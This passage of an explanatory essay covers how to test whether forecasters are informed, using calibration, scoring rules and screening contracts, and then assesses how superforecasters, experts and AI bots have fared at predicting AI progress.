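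Calibration also becomes more useful with two forecasters. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a "cross-calibration" test, which groups days by everyone's combined forecasts. On the days when Carol says 40% and Bob says 30%, the long-run frequency of rain can't match both, so if they often disagree in this way, at least one of them fails. An informed forecaster always passes in the long run, whatever the others do, but an ignorant one who competes with an informed one fails under all but a topologically small set of true probability laws.

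These guarantees require an informed forecaster in the group. If nobody is informed, the forecasters can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test however the data turn out. Olszewski and Sandroni proved this in 2009, according to Foster and Vohra. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of cross-calibration that two ignorant forecasters can't both pass, except on a small set of sequences. But it fails some informed forecasters, and it works only if the ignorant ones don't coordinate their random draws.

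Beating a bad rival is weak evidence of expertise. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin toss decides whether it rains each day. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other always gives 10%. After ten wet and ten dry days, the likelihood ratio favours the first by about 18,000 to 1, although both are wrong.

A proper scoring rule has the same limitation. In the town with the secret coin toss, Carol's expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and Bob's is 0.25, so the rule correctly ranks Carol first. But if Alice has only one forecaster, she doesn't know what score to require. When rain is a fair coin toss, no one can expect to average better than 0.25, but in the alternating town an informed forecaster would score 0. If Alice requires a score below 0.25, she will fail informed forecasters in the coin-toss case, but if she accepts 0.25, anyone can pass by always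 saying 50%. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic score, where the best attainable average depends on the entropy, or unpredictability, of the weather.

### Limiting computing power

Sandroni's theorem shows that a strategy for passing exists, but Bob may not be able to compute it. A test that Lance Fortnow and Vohra published in 2009 treats the sequence of wet and dry days as a binary code. The first part of the record encodes a large number, and the rest may or may not list its factors correctly. If it does, Alice fails any forecaster who had not given a high probability to the factors being correct.

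Alice can check the factors quickly by multiplying them. An informed forecaster is unlikely to fail, because he knows when correct factors are likely to appear, and they rarely appear when they are unlikely. But an ignorant forecaster who wants to pass on every sequence must be able to factor large numbers. No known method lets an ordinary computer do this quickly, and much of cryptography relies on it being hard.

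The test is contrived, since real weather doesn't encode factorizations, and it depends on the assumption that factoring is hard. It also doesn't make ordinary calibration a better test, because Bob can pass that with the simple procedures of Foster or of Fudenberg and Levine. More generally, Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

### Offering a contract

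Alice could also try to offer Bob a contract that he would accept only if he were informed. Paying him to take a test and fining him if he fails won't work if he can manipulate the test, because he then runs no more risk than an informed forecaster. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) prove in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* that if experts differ from impostors only in what they already know, any contract that every expert would accept is also acceptable to every impostor.

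The result is different when expertise means being able to find things out. Two advisers may give a clinical trial the same chance of success, but only a specialist can run and interpret a pilot study first. In one contract designed for this kind of expertise, Alice pays Bob a fee, Bob names the outcome he considers least likely, and he pays a penalty if it occurs.

Suppose a treatment's trial has a 75% chance of success under one theory and a 25% chance under another, and a pilot study points to the correct theory 75% of the time. Alice offers a fee of $45 with a penalty of $100 if the outcome named in the forecast occurs. An impostor who considers the theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, expects to lose $5, and refuses. An expert who starts with the same beliefs can run the study and name the outcome it makes less likely. This lowers the chance of paying the penalty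 to 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%, so the expert expects to gain $7.50 before the cost of the study. If the study costs $5, the expert still expects to gain $2.50, so the contract is worth accepting.

The contract doesn't deter every impostor. One who feels sure that one of the theories is right puts the chance of the penalty at only 25%, expects to gain $20, and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract that every expert would accept will also be accepted by impostors with certain beliefs. To set the fee and the penalty, Alice also needs to know roughly how much the study costs and how much an expert can learn from it.

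## How to judge a real forecaster's record, including predictions about AI

Someone choosing between real forecasters rarely knows that any of them is informed, so the guarantees for comparative tests may not hold. Comparing them on the same questions is still the best place to start, because it doesn't require knowing how hard the questions were. They should be ranked with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

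Suppose Bob and Carol both forecast 100 events, of which 20 happen:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | K | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 20% on all 100 (20 happened) | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Carol | 60% on 30 (15 happened), 5% on 70 (5 happened) | 0.0033 | 0.1214 | 0.1247 |

Carol is less calibrated than Bob, but she has the better record because her forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and his don't. Half of the events she gave a 60% chance happened, compared with one in fourteen of those she gave a 5% chance.

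### Correcting the labels

Carol's calibration error is also easy to correct. Anyone who reads her "60%" as 50% and her "5%" as 7% gets a Brier score of 0.121. Relabeling can't improve Bob's score, because the one probability he gives already matches how often the event happens.

This correction uses frequencies that Alice learns only at the end. Foster and Hart show that she can do nearly as well along the way by replacing each forecast with the fraction of times the event happened after earlier forecasts of the same value. They call this "calibeating" because it beats the forecaster's Brier score by the calibration score. It works whatever the outcomes are, apart from a small loss from having to learn the frequencies, which shrinks roughly as (log t)/t after t forecasts.

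The timid forecaster, who said 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, is an extreme case. After one day of each kind, Alice replaces 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%, and she makes no further errors. With several forecasters, she can group events by the combination of forecasts, such as 60% from Carol and 30% from someone else. But the number of groups grows quickly as forecasters are added, so each group takes longer to fill. Alice also has to wait for outcomes, which makes the method slow for ten-year forecasts.

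### Checking the size of the sample

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, and 14 happen. That is fewer than the 16 expected, but the chance of exactly 14 is 10.9% if the true rate is 80% and 12.4% if it is 60%. The likelihood ratio of 80% to 60% is about 0.88, so the record barely helps to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one who is 20 points too confident. If 40 out of 50 happened, the ratio would be about 97 to 1 in favour of 80%. These figures assume that the events are independent.

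Carol's lead over Bob is also uncertain. Her average penalty is 0.035 lower, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.023. Two equally good forecasters would differ by 0.035 or more about one time in eight.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Chance alone would nearly always produce a gap at least that large between equally skilled teams. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points, which was statistically significant.

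### Padding and cancelling errors

A forecaster can improve an average score by answering easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a 100% hit rate is unimpressive on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who says 50% on each of 20 coin tosses scores 0.25. If they add 80 near-impossible events at 1% each, and none happens, their score falls to 0.05, which is far better than Carol's, although they know nothing useful. Alice should therefore compare two people only on questions that both answered.

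She should also compare the forecaster's score with those of some simple rules. One is to predict the base rate, which exposes forecasters like Bob. Others are to predict that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. These rules can be hard to beat. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large 2022 forecasting study, individual participants failed to beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule on the questions scored so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly.

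Errors in different subjects can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 50 claims about AI progress, of which 45 come true, and 70% to 50 claims about green technology, of which 25 come true. Exactly 70% of all the claims come true, yet the forecaster is 20 points off in both subjects. The tournament's participants did underestimate AI progress and overestimate progress in climate technology. A much larger analysis, which EconoTimes reported in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), covered about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the frequencies but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Alice should split a record by subject before she trusts it. She should also split it by date, because a forecaster who is hedging will tend to follow errors in one direction with errors in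 the other.

### Shading by an informed forecaster

An informed forecaster may not share everything they know. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study an informed forecaster who gains from influencing the listener but has to stay calibrated. They show that this forecaster can blend strong and weak forecasts into vaguer ones, as long as each blend has the right average.

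Suppose an asset has an 80% chance of rising on half of all days and a 20% chance on the other half. An investor buys whenever an analyst's forecast is at least 60%, and the analyst, who knows the true chances, earns a commission on each purchase. If the analyst reports those chances honestly, the investor buys on half of the days. The analyst can instead forecast 60% on all of the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and forecast 20% on the rest. The asset then rises on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, because (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2)/0.75 = 0.6. The analyst is still perfectly calibrated but now earns a commission on three quarters of the days.

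The Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.22 because information is lost, but Alice would notice only if she had an honest rival's score for comparison or some other idea of what score is achievable. She should therefore ask what the forecaster gains from being believed. Exaggeration is easier to catch, because blending can only make forecasts less extreme than the true probabilities. Someone who said 100% and 0% in place of 80% and 20% would fail the calibration test.

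### What calibration is good for

Poor calibration over a long record counts against a forecaster. Philip Tetlock's pundits are the standard example, since most of the good outcomes the optimists predicted and most of the bad outcomes the pessimists predicted did not happen. Treating each group as one bin gives a Brier score of about 0.38 for the optimists and about 0.44 for the pessimists, both much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

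Forecasts of rosy and bleak scenarios were both far too confident. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even though ten-year forecasts from the same period share causes, because bad luck for the rosy scenarios should have helped the bleak ones. Tetlock also found, as Foster and Vohra report, that "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, are better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea.

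Calibration also protects people who act on forecasts. Suppose each of the 100 events that happens costs a user $100 unless they paid to guard against it. Guarding is worthwhile if its price in dollars is below the chance of the event in percent. At a price of $30, a user who follows Bob never guards and loses $2,000. A user who follows Carol guards against 30 events for $900 and loses $500 on the others, for a total of $1,400.

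At a price of $55, Carol's user does worse. Guarding against the 30 events now costs $1,650, which brings the total to $2,150, or $150 more than never guarding. That $150 is the user's regret, the amount they could have saved with a better rule for turning the same forecasts into actions. Carol's user does better than Bob's at any price from about $7 to $50, and worse only from $5 to about $7 and from $50 to $60, which are the gaps between her forecasts and the frequencies.

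Foster and Hart prove that, in general, a user's average regret equals the forecaster's calibration score, measured with a penalty based on that user's gains and losses. Calibrated forecasts therefore leave no regret in the long run for any user whose gains and losses are bounded, and only calibrated forecasts do this for all such users. A good Brier score does not guarantee this. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts optimized for a single scoring rule can leave some users worse off than if they had relied on the base rate, as Carol's user was at $55.

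A forecast's user can have no regret and still have poor information. Bob's forecast is constant, so there is no better way to use it, and his user has no regret at any price. But at a price of $30, that user loses $600 more than Carol's user.

### Do real forecasters cheat like this?

Pundits don't run the Foster–Vohra procedure, drawing lots between forecasts such as 64.5% and 65.5%. An expert has good reason not to start, since Foster and Hart note that running such a procedure would mean ignoring whatever the expert knows. So a calibrated record from someone who wasn't trying to game a test is some evidence in their favour. Tetlock's pundits show that confident people often fail calibration tests, and passing one at least makes that kind of overconfidence less likely.

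Despite this objection, calibration is still not a test of expertise. Bob got a perfect K with one number and no procedure. A forecaster can also pad a record without mathematics, and even without meaning to, by preferring questions that feel safe. Calibration is also weaker evidence when it brings money or reputation, because forecasters then have a reason to aim for it directly. Software could easily follow one of the procedures.

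### Why AI forecasts are hard to score

People often want to know whose date for human-level AI to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records, mostly on geopolitical questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines human-level AI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

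Whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030 is a single question that hasn't resolved, and its answer will be only one data point. If it does arrive by then, the likelihood ratio will favor a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 10% by only 5 to 1. Any calibration record that a forecaster of human-level AI has today must come from other questions.

Shorter-term questions about AI are the obvious substitutes for longer-term ones, but their outcomes depend on shared causes. If each pair of 30 such outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the fraction that happen varies about as much as it would for two independent events. A record on all 30 could therefore make an informed forecaster look badly calibrated or an ignorant one look highly skilled.

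In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd describes two misjudgments that each affected several of his forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier trend, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so many of his forecasts were too low. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

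### How AI forecasters have scored

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has one of the more careful designs. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes, 169 superforecasters and experts took part between June and October 2022, with incentives for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. AI did much better than either group expected on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

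| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If these outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But rapid general progress in AI probably explains all four, in which case the evidence is closer to what a single question would give, a ratio between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

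The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, so here the experts were further off. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

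Another survey had much better results on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were too low on cybersecurity tasks (they forecast 62% and the result was 82%) and too high on software repairs (88% and 80.9%). Their biggest miss was the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they forecast at $16 billion and which was $30.4 billion.

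Many of the 421 expected AI to advance quickly, so their success may show only that they got one trend right. Still, they did better than people who had assumed slower progress. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the institute's panel expected. The score reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range. For the other two, he expected much slower progress than occurred. He chose which predictions to revisit and didn't use a proper scoring rule, so his ranking of forecasters is weaker evidence than the tournament's.

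AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Counting that as a success, Todd's forecast of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 has a Brier score of 0.86. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast has a respectable score of 0.16, but mostly because its deadline is so distant. A fair comparison would use the same deadline for everyone, and preferably several deadlines, so that the scores reflect timing.

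Predictions without probabilities are even harder to judge. Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one success among five settled predictions. Three of the misses were claims about 2025 by company leaders. The two findings are compatible because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. The five predictions were also chosen for being high-profile, and they are too few to rank anyone.

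### Did skill in geopolitics carry over?

The superforecasters' record did not carry over well to the tournament's AI questions. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% from the experts. Todd likewise finds that they underestimated recent AI progress more than any other group except the general public, possibly because their habits suit slower subjects. Expecting little change works well for many geopolitical questions, but it worked poorly for AI after 2022.

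Superforecasters' skill was still of some use outside geopolitics. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, they and the experts both did far better than educated members of the public. Superforecasters have also been changing their minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half the gap between the two groups.

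In the same survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Both groups were still too cautious about the near term. In late April and early May 2026, their median forecasts for the longest software task AI could complete with that reliability by the end of the year were about three and a half hours. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported that a model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

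Averages like these also hide large differences within each group. Superforecasters' median forecast for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, was low, but the most optimistic quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A person's own record on AI questions is therefore a better guide than the label "superforecaster" or "expert".

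Even a good record of forecasting AI benchmark scores may not show whose long-range views to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much the benchmarks matter. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

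More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.
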